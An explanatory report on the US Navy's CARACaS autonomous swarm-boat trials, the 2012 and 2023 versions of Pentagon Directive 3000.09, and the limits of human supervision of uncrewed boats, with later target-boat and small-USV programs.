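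In the same example, a 30-second check on a single intruder leaves only 15 seconds less for the later decision, and the sailor may learn something useful while checking. With ten intruders at once, checking each in turn would take five minutes, more than twice as long as the attack. The case for letting software begin an approach is therefore much stronger against a swarm than against a single boat.

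Uncrewed boats also remove one pressure to shoot. Sailors aboard a guard boat may have only seconds to decide whether their lives are in danger, but a supervisor can risk losing an uncrewed boat to find out what a stranger wants. Brizzolara stressed in ONR's release that nobody would be at risk if an adversary fired on the boats. Tucker quotes Paul Scharre and James Marshall, who argue in a piece for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that vehicles with nobody aboard can take greater risks.

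A warning can supply evidence about intent that a camera cannot. In the earlier harbor example, with 0.95 true alarms expected for every 9.95 false ones, only 9% of the alarms were correct. Suppose 90% of hostile boats keep coming after a warning, but only 5% of harmless ones do. The chance that a flagged vessel is hostile, given that it keeps coming, is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.90}{0.95 \times 0.90 + 9.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.63$$

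If a vessel ignores the warning, the chance that it is hostile rises from 9% to 63%. But more than one in three of the vessels that ignore the warning would still be harmless. Their drivers might have a broken radio, not understand the language or be panicking. Firing automatically at that point would be indefensible in peacetime.

This test does not work if the boats surround a vessel before its crew has had a chance to leave. Even a harmless crew then cannot answer a warning by turning away, so the supervisor cannot judge the crew's intent from the fact that the vessel stays. The boats on the James River moved close enough together to seal off any escape. Surrounding a vessel also stops it from moving freely, risks a collision and may frighten the people aboard into doing something dangerous. It is harder to undo than an approach, particularly if some of the boats carry guns.

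Requiring a person to decide only whether to fire is therefore enough when the boats approach and trail a vessel, provided that a supervisor can correct mistakes, but not when they encircle it. A person should decide separately whether to encircle a vessel, after a warning whenever there is time. This would not require anyone to steer each boat. War on the Rocks (2015) argued that as swarms grow, human control has to shift from individual vehicles to the swarm as a whole, and an order to surround a specific vessel directs the whole swarm in this way.

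### What Directive 3000.09 required in 2012

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was less strict than ONR's promise. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the version in force during both trials, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve each shot.

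Even senior officers have misread the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021, a colonel said it required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes him and calls him "simply wrong".

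The 2012 directive, as quoted by FAS, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that a person has selected. Under ONR's rule, an armed CARACaS boat would be semi-autonomous, even if it steered itself.

Autonomous weapons generally needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons from this requirement. It also exempted weapons that select their own targets under human supervision to defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. For ships, this second exemption covered only "onboard defense". A gun on a separate escort boat would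 not clearly have qualified, so the Navy would probably have needed senior approval to let the boats on the James River choose their own targets and fire.

Under the directive, if an uncrewed platform loses radio contact, a semi-autonomous weapon on it must not select and engage any target that an authorized person had not already selected. The rule does not forbid the weapon from engaging a target selected before the link failed.

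### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The new text is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds ethical principles for artificial intelligence and a flowchart for the review, but it still does not ban any type of weapon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive revised the old policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

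The changes to the exemptions are substantial for boats like these, though. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) extends the exemption for defending crewed ships from "onboard" to "networked" defense, which seems to describe a ring of escort boats. It does the same for bases, even when the weapon is elsewhere, which could include a harbor patrol. A new clause exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels on operations. The table applies both versions to several arrangements, and some entries depend on interpretation.

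| Arrangement | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed boats approach, trail or block a vessel | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |
| A sailor selects the target and orders an armed boat to fire | No senior review | No senior review |
| Supervised escort boats select targets and fire to stop a massed attack on a crewed ship | Probably senior review | Probably exempt |
| A supervised, uncrewed boat on operations selects targets and fires to defend itself | Senior review | Exempt |

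The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The directive does not explain how this applies to crewed boats, which include almost all small attack boats. If a crewed boat counts as equipment, software could select it as a target without senior review, even though the shot might kill everyone aboard.

The clause on defending uncrewed vessels would matter most for boats that approach unfamiliar vessels without an operator's order. Software could send an armed boat toward a fishing vessel, the fishing crew could react badly, and the boat could then fire in its own defense without any senior official having reviewed the weapon. Who decides on the approach therefore matters, even under a policy about the use of force. The general requirements for testing, human judgment and compliance with the law of war would still apply.

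The definitions in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) are also relevant to the labels that the Chesapeake Bay boats used. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla. A general class or type of target does not count as a specific group. If programmers listed certain types of boat as enemies and armed boats then fired on any match, those armed boats would be autonomous weapons by this definition, even though people had written the list.

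A weapon is semi-autonomous under the 2023 text if its designers *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The sailor's role can therefore depend on instructions alone, with no physical barrier to stop the software from firing. A weapon that also has an autonomous mode loses the exemption for semi-autonomous systems, so adding an automatic attack behavior to an armed boat could change the boat's legal category even if the Navy rarely used that behavior.

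The 2023 definition of fielding covers operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so neither demonstration would have needed approval for fielding. A program could still need approval before formal development.

### Unarmed interception and the update ordered in 2026

Both versions of the directive exclude unarmed platforms. CNAS (2023), in an annotated comparison of the two texts, notes that the newer one makes this clearer by referring to "armed platforms", which leaves out unarmed surveillance drones. If the boats in the 2016 trial were unarmed, the directive, which is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, would not apply to them either, even though their software could pick a vessel, label it an enemy and follow it.

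Groups that mix armed and unarmed boats are harder to classify. On the James River, some boats had guns and others may have had none, but all of them could help to trap an intruder. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force applied by a weapon system, so it would cover an automatic microwave weapon. Whether it covers blocking a vessel with a hull is less clear, because it deals with engaging targets and does not mention obstruction. It also does not specify whether an unarmed boat that holds a vessel in place and an armed boat that shoots it count as one weapon system.

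The answer to that question may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS argues for treating the whole *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive could then cover software that sends an unarmed boat to find and hold a target if another boat fired on it.

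Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried update would weaken the existing safeguards. In a letter to the secretary of defense, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The definitions are also in dispute, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of starting again. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

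## What the human supervisor could see, change and stop

A sailor who has to approve a shot, or call back a boat that is following the wrong vessel, depends on the screen display and a working radio link. Published accounts of the two trials describe the display and the link only in outline.

### The display and the commands

In 2014 the supervising sailor watched a graphic of the boats and their surroundings, with a radar overlay. Navy officials told reporters that the sailor would need to step in only if a boat did not respond as expected.

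The overlay lets the supervisor check the boats' shared record against the radar image. If a radar echo appears where the record has no contact, the boats have probably missed a vessel. A small wooden boat that reflects little radar could be missing from both, and the supervisor could not detect the mistake from the display.

According to The Christian Science Monitor, the sailor was to work from a command ship and could take control of any boat at any moment. But a sailor driving one boat has little attention left for the others.

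The supervisor's role in choosing the target is less clear. In one account from 2014, an operator with a laptop told the boats which vessel to pursue. Government Technology's *Navy Debuts Unmanned Robotic Boats with New Swarm Capability* reports instead that a crewed aircraft identified the threat and sent a signal directly to the boats. If so, the supervisor may have learned of the pursuit only as it began.

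In 2016 the boats sent status updates to the supervisor, but the Office of Naval Research did not publish what the updates contained. Because the software assigned the tasks, Wolf and colleagues left the supervisor only to monitor the boats and handle exceptions. An exception might be an engine fault, a boat that ignored an order or a harmless vessel that the software had labeled an enemy. The supervisor could relabel a contact, but Breaking Defense wrote that "the human only had to watch" as long as the boats behaved correctly.

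Monitoring the boats is difficult because the supervisor needs some evidence besides their own reports. On a chart, a symbol marked "friendly" looks the same whether the label is right or wrong. To check it, the supervisor needs a picture of the vessel, and the published accounts do not mention whether the boats sent any. Pictures also take much longer to send than position reports. On a link that carries 10 kilobits a second, for example, a 50-byte position report takes 0.04 seconds to arrive, while a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 40 seconds.

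### Stopping a boat

Klunder told reporters that the 2014 system had three fail-safes, according to Tucker, but no single account lists all three. Popular Science reported that the boats would stop themselves if they lost the controller's signal, and that the controller also had a kill switch. De Luce wrote that researchers could halt a malfunctioning boat over either of two separate communications links. Klunder may have been counting the automatic stop and each of the two links.

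The automatic stop halts a boat if its radio fails, without anyone having to notice the problem. If the radio works but the tracking software has missed a kayak, the boat will stop only if somebody notices and presses the kill switch.

A second link helps when one fails alone. If each link fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. But jamming or a power failure in the control room could take out both at once.

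Brizzolara described a boat that had lost contact as "dead in the water". It would still drift with the current, and it could not give way to other traffic. In a narrow channel it would become an obstacle, possibly for the ship it was guarding, and during an encirclement it would leave a gap. These risks are acceptable in a river trial, where staff can collect the boat. De Luce described the fail-safes as precautions the researchers took for the demonstration, so the Navy may have planned something different for operations.

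### When the radio link fails

If a boat is meant to stop when it loses contact, its designers must decide how long it should wait without a signal before stopping. Suppose it expects a signal every second, and 5% of the signals fail to arrive. If the boat stops after one missed signal, it will stop about every 20 seconds. If it waits for five misses in a row, it will stop falsely only about once every 39 days, if the misses are independent. Real misses tend to come in bursts, for example when a passing ship blocks the signal, so false stops would be more frequent. A longer wait also lets the boat travel farther after it loses contact. At 30 knots, it covers 77 meters in five seconds.

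A rule that stops a boat when it loses radio contact protects the public from a runaway boat, but it also lets an enemy disable the whole group by jamming the radio link. Every boat with this rule stops within seconds, and the ship loses its escort. The attacker doesn't have to damage or approach the boats.

Breaking Defense linked the boats' low-bandwidth design to potential adversaries' growing ability to disrupt American networks, and described robots as increasingly able to keep fighting despite such disruption. Motherboard reported a simpler explanation from Molina, that the network was deliberately rudimentary and just good enough for that demonstration.

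Both explanations may be true, but neither shows that the boats could work through jamming. A link that carries little data is easier to keep open, but a boat's programming determines what it does once the link is lost. The published accounts do not describe anyone jamming the boats in 2016 or cutting them off from the supervisor, or what the boats were programmed to do if that happened.

A boat that carries on without a link to its supervisor keeps guarding the harbor, but nobody can correct it. If it has mistaken a fishing boat for an enemy, it may follow that boat for miles. If jamming also cuts the boats off from one another, their shared record goes out of date.

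A compromise is possible if the rule depends on the task. A boat that loses contact might break off any pursuit, start no new ones, continue its patrol for ten minutes and then go home. An armed boat could also lock its gun. This limits the harm from a mistake, but an enemy can still end the patrol by jamming the link for ten minutes. Engineers and commanders have to choose between these risks beforehand, because the supervisor cannot intervene once the link is lost.

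### Forty people replaced by one

Klunder said that a maneuver that used to take 40 people now took one, according to Tucker. Smithsonian Magazine reported a similar Navy estimate, that such an escort would ordinarily need as many as 40 people. Klunder valued this saving because he thought a shortage of people sometimes kept the Navy from sending more patrol boats to escort its larger ships.

The figure of 40 can be reconstructed from De Luce's report that three or four sailors usually operate each boat, which means 13 boats need 39 to 52. Popular Science gave a crew of four or five, or 52 to 65 people in total. But it estimated the saving at 40 to 50 people, which fits De Luce's smaller crews better.

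The "one" is more doubtful. Spatial Integrated Systems led the integration work for both trials. In an announcement that Shephard Media reported in 2019, the company said that five USVs had worked as a team under one operator in the 2014 event, "without safety riders or remote control". A safety rider is a person aboard who can take over if the software fails. The company was promoting its next trial, but it was well placed to know how many boats the operator had, and its figure agrees with the best-supported count of self-steering boats.

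On this evidence, one person supervised five of the 13 boats. If people drove the other eight by remote control, that probably took eight drivers, because Navy target boats ordinarily need one operator each, according to JPL. Nine people would then have done the work of 39 to 52, a reduction of about 80%, which is much smaller than a reduction from 40 people to one.

Nine is also a minimum, because a helicopter crew did the initial spotting and somebody had to be ready to halt a malfunctioning boat. Other people must have launched, fueled and repaired the boats and maintained their sensors and computers. The accounts of the trial don't give numbers for any of these roles. Crewed boats need fuel and repairs too, so a fair comparison would count everyone needed for each kind of boat, but Klunder's figure seems to cover only the people operating the boats.

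Popular Science extended the claim to round-the-clock patrols, which would need one new sailor at the controls every few hours instead of 50 sailors on the water. Crewed boats also have to change crews during a long patrol, so a longer patrol frees more sailors in total without increasing the number that each operator replaces.

The best evidence on staffing in 2016 comes from photo captions. A U.S. Navy photo from 30 September shows Christine Parrett at her station aboard a vessel called the Navy Relentless, where she "monitors the operation of one of four" boats. In a photo from 3 October, which accompanies the Office of Naval Research (ONR) material on the trial, Carl Conti oversees "the unmanned boat operators" aboard the same vessel. The trial therefore had several operators and someone in charge of them, although ONR's press release mentions only "a human supervisor".

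The captions do not give the number of operators, but if each boat had its own, five people were watching four boats. Extra staff would have been sensible in a test of new software among other traffic, and their presence does not mean that the boats needed them. But a trial with one person per boat could not show that one person is enough to supervise several.

The Engineer's *US Navy tests unmanned boat swarm* puts the operators on shore. The two captions are better evidence because they place particular people on a vessel on a specific date, though some staff may also have worked ashore. Neither caption gives a military rank, and Motherboard described the people at the remote stations as researchers, so the operators were probably civilians. Engineers who had worked on the software might notice a fault sooner than sailors trained only to use it.

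### How many boats one person can supervise

De Luce and Popular Science reported that one sailor could supervise up to 20 boats, though neither trial used that many. According to Tucker, Klunder imagined future maneuvers with 20 or even 30.

Researchers who study how people work with robots have a simple way to examine such a claim. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once:

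$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops paying attention to it. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person must then spend on it. Olsen and Goodrich called interaction time "interaction effort" because most of it is thinking, which is hard to time.

If a boat can run alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one supervisor can handle 11 boats, since there is time to attend to ten others before the first needs attention again. This number, called the fan-out, is 330 seconds divided by 30 seconds. For one supervisor to handle 20 boats, each would have to run alone for 9.5 minutes while the supervisor attended to the other 19.

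| Boats per supervisor | Neglect time needed if each interaction takes 30 seconds | Neglect time needed if each takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 13 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 9.5 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 30 | 14.5 minutes | 29 minutes |

A boat that a person drives by remote control has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

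On a quiet patrol, a boat that can plan its own route and avoid traffic may realistically be left alone for 9.5 minutes, but that is far too long during an attack. At 20 knots a boat travels almost six kilometers in that time, and the 30-knot intruder in the earlier example reached the ship in just over two minutes.

Olsen and Goodrich also calculated the share of a person's attention that one robot takes, which is $IT/(NT+IT)$. For the patrol boat in the example, the share is one-eleventh, or 9%. If a boat trailing a suspect needs 30 seconds of attention after every 30 seconds alone, it takes half of the supervisor's time, which leaves room for five boats on patrol. If two boats are trailing suspects and two are on patrol, as in the 2016 runs with two intruders, the four boats together need 118% of one person's attention. The times are invented, but they show how a supervisor who could manage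 11 boats on patrol might not keep up with four during an incident.

The formula also assumes that boats need help at different times. If fog comes down and all 20 boats need help at once, for 30 seconds each, the last one waits 9.5 minutes.

Adding boats can also lengthen each interaction. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divided interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Deciding takes longer when there are more robots to review, and recalling gets harder when they are in many different situations. In the example above, if each boat beyond the eleventh adds one second to every interaction, each interaction takes 39 seconds when there are 20 boats. Each boat must then run alone for more than 12 minutes instead of 9.5.

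Tests of a robot by itself tend to overstate its neglect time, which is how long it can work without human attention. Olsen and Wood first gave a simulated robot a random starting point and goal and measured how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than when people used the robots. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early. They also distrusted the robots with small problems and gave them shorter goals than necessary. A sailor who sees a boat heading toward a ferry may also redirect it early, even if the software would have turned it in time.

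A long neglect time doesn't always mean a better boat. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next difficulty. A slow patrol boat would need less supervision, but it would reach intruders later.

Early estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, ranged from less than one, where two or three people operated a single robot, to 12–16. Twenty boats per sailor is above that range. One sailor could still manage twenty boats if they needed help very rarely, but the Navy would have to measure how often they need it.

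### What neither trial measured

ONR's releases, the news reports and the abstract by Wolf and colleagues give no figures for the supervisor's workload, reaction time or missed errors.

The 2014 scenario was easy to supervise. Government Technology reported that the enemy was a single vessel that remained stationary during the exercise, and a stationary target gives a supervisor much more time to notice a mistake than a dodging one. This report seems to conflict with Tucker's account of an intruder moving too close to the ship, unless the intruder stopped before the boats reached it. The traffic was more demanding because the boats had to avoid dozens of ships and obstacles on the river.

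Olsen and Wood described two ways to measure fan-out, the number of robots a person can handle. One is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving. This is slow, since testing eight group sizes with ten 20-minute runs each would take about 27 hours. The faster way is to give a person more robots than anyone could use and count how many are active on average. Neither trial could have found the supervisor's limit this way, because with four boats in the water, the highest fan-out anyone could have observed was four.

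Measuring spare attention is also useful, because a person can look in control but have no time left for anything unexpected. Olsen and Goodrich described an experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. Those using the more autonomous of two control schemes did many more sums and also drove slightly better. The difference in sums was statistically significant even with very few participants. The Navy could run the same test on a supervisor with four, eight and 13 boats to see when the supervisor's arithmetic gets worse.

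Measuring how many errors a supervisor misses requires another kind of test, in which experimenters plant mistakes. They might label 20 harmless vessels as enemies and record how many labels the supervisor corrects and how quickly. If a sailor caught 19 of the 20 errors while watching four boats but only 12 while watching 13 boats, the Navy would have reason to set the limit well below 13. Without such results, the figure of 20 boats per sailor is a forecast.

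The Navy still makes similar claims. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* describes a later test of eight small USVs running software other than CARACaS. The Navy says this software lets a single operator manage several vessels, but the article gives no workload figures.

### Orders to the whole group

A supervisor can also command the group as a whole, as Scharre proposed for large swarms in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). The supervisor might order the swarm to disperse, encircle or evade, and let the vehicles work out where each one goes. The supervisor could also write a detailed plan for the swarm to adapt, or change the swarm's goals and preferences to produce the desired behavior.

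Giving orders to the whole group increases fan-out, the number of boats one person can control. If an order takes 30 seconds to give, ordering 20 boats separately takes ten minutes, while a single order to the group takes 30 seconds regardless of its size. Relabeling a contact in 2016 worked partly like this, because the supervisor changed one entry and the software determined which boat should respond.

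Group orders do less to reduce the work of handling exceptions. If each boat has one problem an hour that takes 30 seconds to fix, 20 boats take up ten minutes of the hour and 100 boats take up 50. Scharre proposed dividing the work when it becomes too much for one person, either by splitting the swarm or by giving people different functions. One person could monitor the condition of the vehicles, another could set goals, and a third could approve high-risk actions such as the use of force. This would require three people instead of the one the Navy advertised, but the person deciding whether to shoot would not have to deal with a failing engine at the same time.

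Scharre described four ways to organize a swarm. A central planner can give each vehicle its task, or squad leaders can pass orders down. The vehicles can also agree on a plan by voting or bidding, or each can react to the others, as birds in a flock do. The 2014 boats were closest to this last type. How the 2016 boats planned together is not public.

Central planning can produce a good plan quickly, but it needs more bandwidth and fails if the planner is cut off. Vehicles that react to one another are harder to disable all at once, but their actions are harder to predict. Scharre thought the best swarm would use bandwidth when it was available and switch to decentralized decisions when it was not. Under the 2014 rule, by contrast, boats shut down when they lost contact.

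Less predictable boats are also harder to supervise, because it is difficult to recognize a malfunction without knowing what correct behavior looks like. Scharre wrote that controllers would need training to judge when to correct the machines and when a correction would make things worse. For example, a supervisor might see a boat leave its patrol area and order it back without realizing that the group had just sent it after a second intruder.

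## What became of CARACaS after 2016

Tucker reported Klunder's 2014 forecast that CARACaS would be fully operational the next year, and Government Technology quoted Klunder as saying, "This train is moving really fast." Two years later the Office of Naval Research was still running demonstrations, and no known public account describes a Navy unit escorting ships or guarding a harbor with CARACaS boats. The best-documented regular use is in Navy target boats, which play small attackers in exercises. Software built on CARACaS was steering them by 2020.

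One year was very short by the Navy's standards. Phillips (2025), in *Accelerating Capability to the Fleet*, a dissertation on small uncrewed boats, cites 7 to 12 years as the normal time for a major program to deliver equipment, not counting the time spent beforehand writing the requirements and securing a budget. Klunder may have thought that a cheap kit for boats the Navy already owned could skip most of this process. But ONR funds research and does not equip the fleet, so another part of the Navy would have had to adopt the boats and pay to run them.

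At the end of 2016, CARACaS worked on more than 15 types of small test boat, according to Breaking Defense, about twice as many as in spring 2014. That figure shows how easily engineers could install the software, but it doesn't measure how many boats sailors were using.

### Sea Hunter

Breaking Defense also reported that Sea Hunter, then the world's largest uncrewed vessel, carried components of CARACaS. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned the ship to trail submarines. The company Leidos developed its autonomy system, drawing partly on CARACaS and partly on software from DARPA's work on driverless cars.

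Sea Hunter is still in use. *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group*, a company press release published by Seapower Magazine in September 2026, announced that the ship had taken part in RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise in the Pacific, and that a similar vessel, Seahawk, had operated with an aircraft carrier's strike group. Ten years of updates could have replaced everything that came from JPL, and no known source shows whether any of it remains.

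The Navy has been slow to adopt vessels of this size too. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, wrote that the service had "persistently struggled" with medium and larger uncrewed vessels. A month later, Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, reported the first deployment of a medium uncrewed vessel, a decade after Sea Hunter's launch.

### Target boats that play the attacker

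The Navy's Seaborne Targets Engineering Branch, at Port Hueneme in California, runs the target boats that crews use to test weapons and tactics. Each boat normally needed its own operator, so the branch asked JPL for software that would let one person command several. The eventual goal was a fully autonomous mock enemy. JPL adapted CARACaS, which ONR had demonstrated protecting a ship from small attackers, to simulate an attacking force.

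*Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. The researchers used HSMSTs, which had also been on the James River in 2014. Each boat broadcast only its position, velocity and operating mode, between 3 and 10 times a second, so the boats could not bid for jobs or announce their plans. The Navy had set this limit before JPL began.

An operator directed the group through a *virtual leader*, an imaginary boat on the screen. The operator steered it with a joystick or gave it waypoints, and the real boats took up positions around it in a line, a wedge or another formation. One person could direct several formations by switching between virtual leaders. Another advantage, according to Halpin-Chan and colleagues, is that a virtual leader can't be destroyed during a test.

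For some formations, the operator's command told each boat which position to take. For others, the boats worked it out themselves. Each boat looked for the assignment with the lowest total cost for the whole group:

$$\min_A \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(x_i, A(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the location of boat $i$, $A(x_i)$ is the position it takes in the formation, and $c$ is the cost of getting there. Every boat ran the same calculation on the same data, so they all reached the same assignment without negotiating. Vander Hook and colleagues thought this worked because the boats used the locations they had radioed to one another. Boats that relied on their own cameras and radar would have had slightly different data and might have calculated different assignments. The 2016 boats could have divided their work by a similar method, but the paper does not connect its method to theirs.

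Boats that change places also have to avoid one another. JPL again used velocity obstacles, but in a version where both boats in an encounter do part of the avoiding. The engineers added a rule that the other boats make way for the one with the farthest to go. In 100 simulated starts, the rule cut the median time to get into formation from 157 to 138 seconds. Without the rule, three runs had not finished after 300 seconds.

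### The tests of 2018 and 2019

JPL and the target branch ran trials with up to four boats in California and Hawaii between 2017 and 2020. They began with simple collision tests, including one in which they ordered all four boats to pass through the same point.

In a week of trials in July 2018, they timed 37 changes of formation. They compared each time with a lower bound, which is how long the slowest boat would need if it could turn instantly and had no other boats in its way. For a boat with top speed $u_b$, whose place in the formation is a distance $d$ away and moving at a lower speed $u_t$, the bound is

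$$t_{LB} = \frac{d}{u_t\cos\theta + \sqrt{u_b^2 - u_t^2\sin^2\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the formation's course and the direction from that place to the boat. Suppose the formation moves at 25 knots and the boats can reach 35. A boat 100 meters directly ahead of its place needs at least 3 seconds, because the place is coming toward it. A boat 100 meters directly behind needs at least 19 seconds, because it has only 10 knots to spare.

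The real boats took between 1.6 and 12.9 times the lower bound, with a median of 4.0, compared with 2.6 in simulation. In the slowest change relative to its bound, the last boat in a column had to move to the front while the formation traveled at 25 knots. This took 3 minutes 50 seconds, long enough for the formation to cover about three kilometers, compared with a lower bound of 18 seconds and a simulated time of just under two minutes. Vander Hook and colleagues wrote that the boats performed close to the simulations, which overstates how well runs like this one matched. Some of the slowest runs took place in rougher seas, which the simulator did not model.

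The deciding test was a week-long "final exam" in 2019 against a competing system. The Navy ran these tests single-blind and included formations, speeds and maneuvers that the developers had not seen in the requirements, so they could not tune their software to them. Operators set a safety buffer around each boat, from a few boat lengths to hundreds of meters. If two buffers overlapped, the boats failed the test, and the software was designed to stop them.

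The leading rival method, called potential fields, treats hazards as if they pushed the boat away. JPL's boats had no buffer violations in the final exam, generally got into formation faster and earned the maximum score. The exam is stronger evidence than either ONR demonstration because the customer designed it and kept part of it secret. But the account comes from the winning team, which never received the rival team's data. Its detailed table of times also comes from 2018, so the margin of victory is not public.

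Safety violations occurred elsewhere in the trials. Vander Hook and colleagues attributed all of them to occasional radio timeouts, which left the boats without current information about their neighbors. On one long transit, the base station apparently lost contact with three boats for a time, but they carried on in formation because they could still exchange data with one another. In 2014, by contrast, a boat that lost its controller's signal was supposed to stop.

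The Navy chose JPL's software, and Vander Hook and colleagues reported that it was actively deployed as of 2020. On an undated project page, JPL says it expects the Navy to keep using CARACaS on closed test ranges. These are the latest known reports of CARACaS in service, and they do not establish that any boats still run it in late 2026.

The version that entered service left out the cameras and traffic rules that had taken up much of ONR's effort. Its boats could detect only other boats that carried the branch's transmitters, and they often broke the rules of the road, so the system would not have been safe outside a test range. Vander Hook and colleagues called it software for test ranges "with some promise for real-world use".

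### Safety drivers and a more direct operator

A safety driver usually sat in each boat, ready to take over. The team left the drivers out for live fire, for the roughest conditions, and when the boats were moving too fast or too close together for a person to react. At full speed and close range, a wrong maneuver can cause a collision in less than a second, so in some of the most dangerous runs only software could prevent a crash.

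People also distrusted maneuvers that were correct. The fastest way into a new formation sometimes sent a boat backward relative to the group and then into a hairpin turn, which the boat operators called a "Crazy Ivan". Observers preferred the boat to slow down and let its place in the formation catch up. They had asked for the fastest maneuvers, but JPL often ended up imitating a human driver unless a surprising move had a clear benefit.

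One operator ran the week-long test that Halpin-Chan and colleagues described, so the test met the aim of having each person command more boats. But Vander Hook and colleagues wrote that each outing also required a full-time safety operator for every boat, a fully staffed operations center and some of the software's developers.

The target boats' operator had a more direct role than the supervisor of the 2016 demonstration on the Chesapeake Bay. The target boats changed the shape or direction of their formation only on command, whereas the 2016 boats could leave their patrol and follow a vessel without an order. The missions explain most of the difference. In a harbor patrol, nobody knows in advance when or from where an unknown vessel will arrive, so the boats are more useful if they can respond without waiting for orders. In a weapons test, the staff want a particular attack and may need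 to repeat it exactly, so a target boat that departed from the plan could spoil the test.

The equipment also limited the software. Target boats that could not detect other traffic could not choose a vessel to chase. The branch also had two decades of experience with remote control, and it required that an operator be able to take over any boat at any time. The operator set the maximum speed and chose a heading to suit the waves, because the software did not account for them. The formation also required human input, but the software avoided collisions without it.

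### Six faster boats from another laboratory

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran six of the branch's target boats together in late September 2016, the year before JPL's trials with the branch began. In December, APL announced that the boats had patrolled a restricted area at up to 35 knots, searched it together, detected and tracked targets, met up with one another, and carried out pursuits and escorts. APL supplied the autonomy hardware and software and connected them to the Navy's existing boat controls, so this was not a CARACaS trial.

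Its operator could plan missions "on-the-fly", but the release does not specify who chose the vessel to pursue or whether a person had to approve the pursuit. A later project page, Johns Hopkins APL's *Swarming Uncrewed Surface Vehicles*, gives a speed of more than 40 knots and adds "bad-actor engagement and coordinated attack scenarios". The boats can go that fast, but the release's figure of 35 knots is safer because the release is more specific and closer to the event. Neither source explains what an engagement involved.

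| | ONR, 2016 | APL, 2016 | Target-boat project, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | CARACaS | APL's own | Built on CARACaS |
| Boats | 4 | 6 | Up to 4 |
| How they located other vessels | Onboard sensors and a shared record | Target detection, method not given | Radio reports from the other boats |
| Who started a pursuit | Software, unless the supervisor intervened | Not reported | The boats did not pursue vessels |

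APL's boats combined the speed of the target-boat project with tasks like those in ONR's harbor patrol. That would be the most impressive of the three if the boats relied only on their own sensors in ordinary traffic, but the release does not describe the sensors or the traffic, or give the number of failed runs.

### The Navy's small boats in 2025 and 2026

The Navy's current small uncrewed boats come from a newer effort. Phillips traces one program to a 12-week study that began in May 2022 and led to boats for the Pacific Fleet by 2025. By his count, going from an idea to boats in quantity took about three years, which is fast for the Navy but three times as long as Klunder had allowed. Phillips does not name the boats, to avoid disclosing classified information.

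Public sources name several types of unmanned boat. The US Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) describes the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC. The Navy awarded a production contract for the GARC in July 2024 and a large contract for a second type in May 2025. It was buying both in quantity, but in August 2025 it still described its use of them as experimentation. In 2024, its top admiral had set a goal of having commanders routinely use proven robotic systems by 2027.

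Some of these boats run the Autonomy Baseline Library, a collection of software that the government can reuse on different craft. The library follows a Navy standard for how software components connect, so engineers can replace one part, such as hazard avoidance, without changing the rest. Johns Hopkins APL developed it with two Navy centers and industry partners, according to the laboratory's article *Rapidly Fielding Autonomous Systems at Sea* (2024). Navy operators used it in a 2024 exercise at San Diego to command three GARCs and one larger boat, which avoided hazards and held position relative to a moving vessel. The article does not report that the boats selected targets or used weapons.

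The library does some of the same jobs as CARACaS, but no known source indicates that one grew out of the other. APL does not mention JPL or CARACaS in its account of the library's development, although it does not name the industry partners either.

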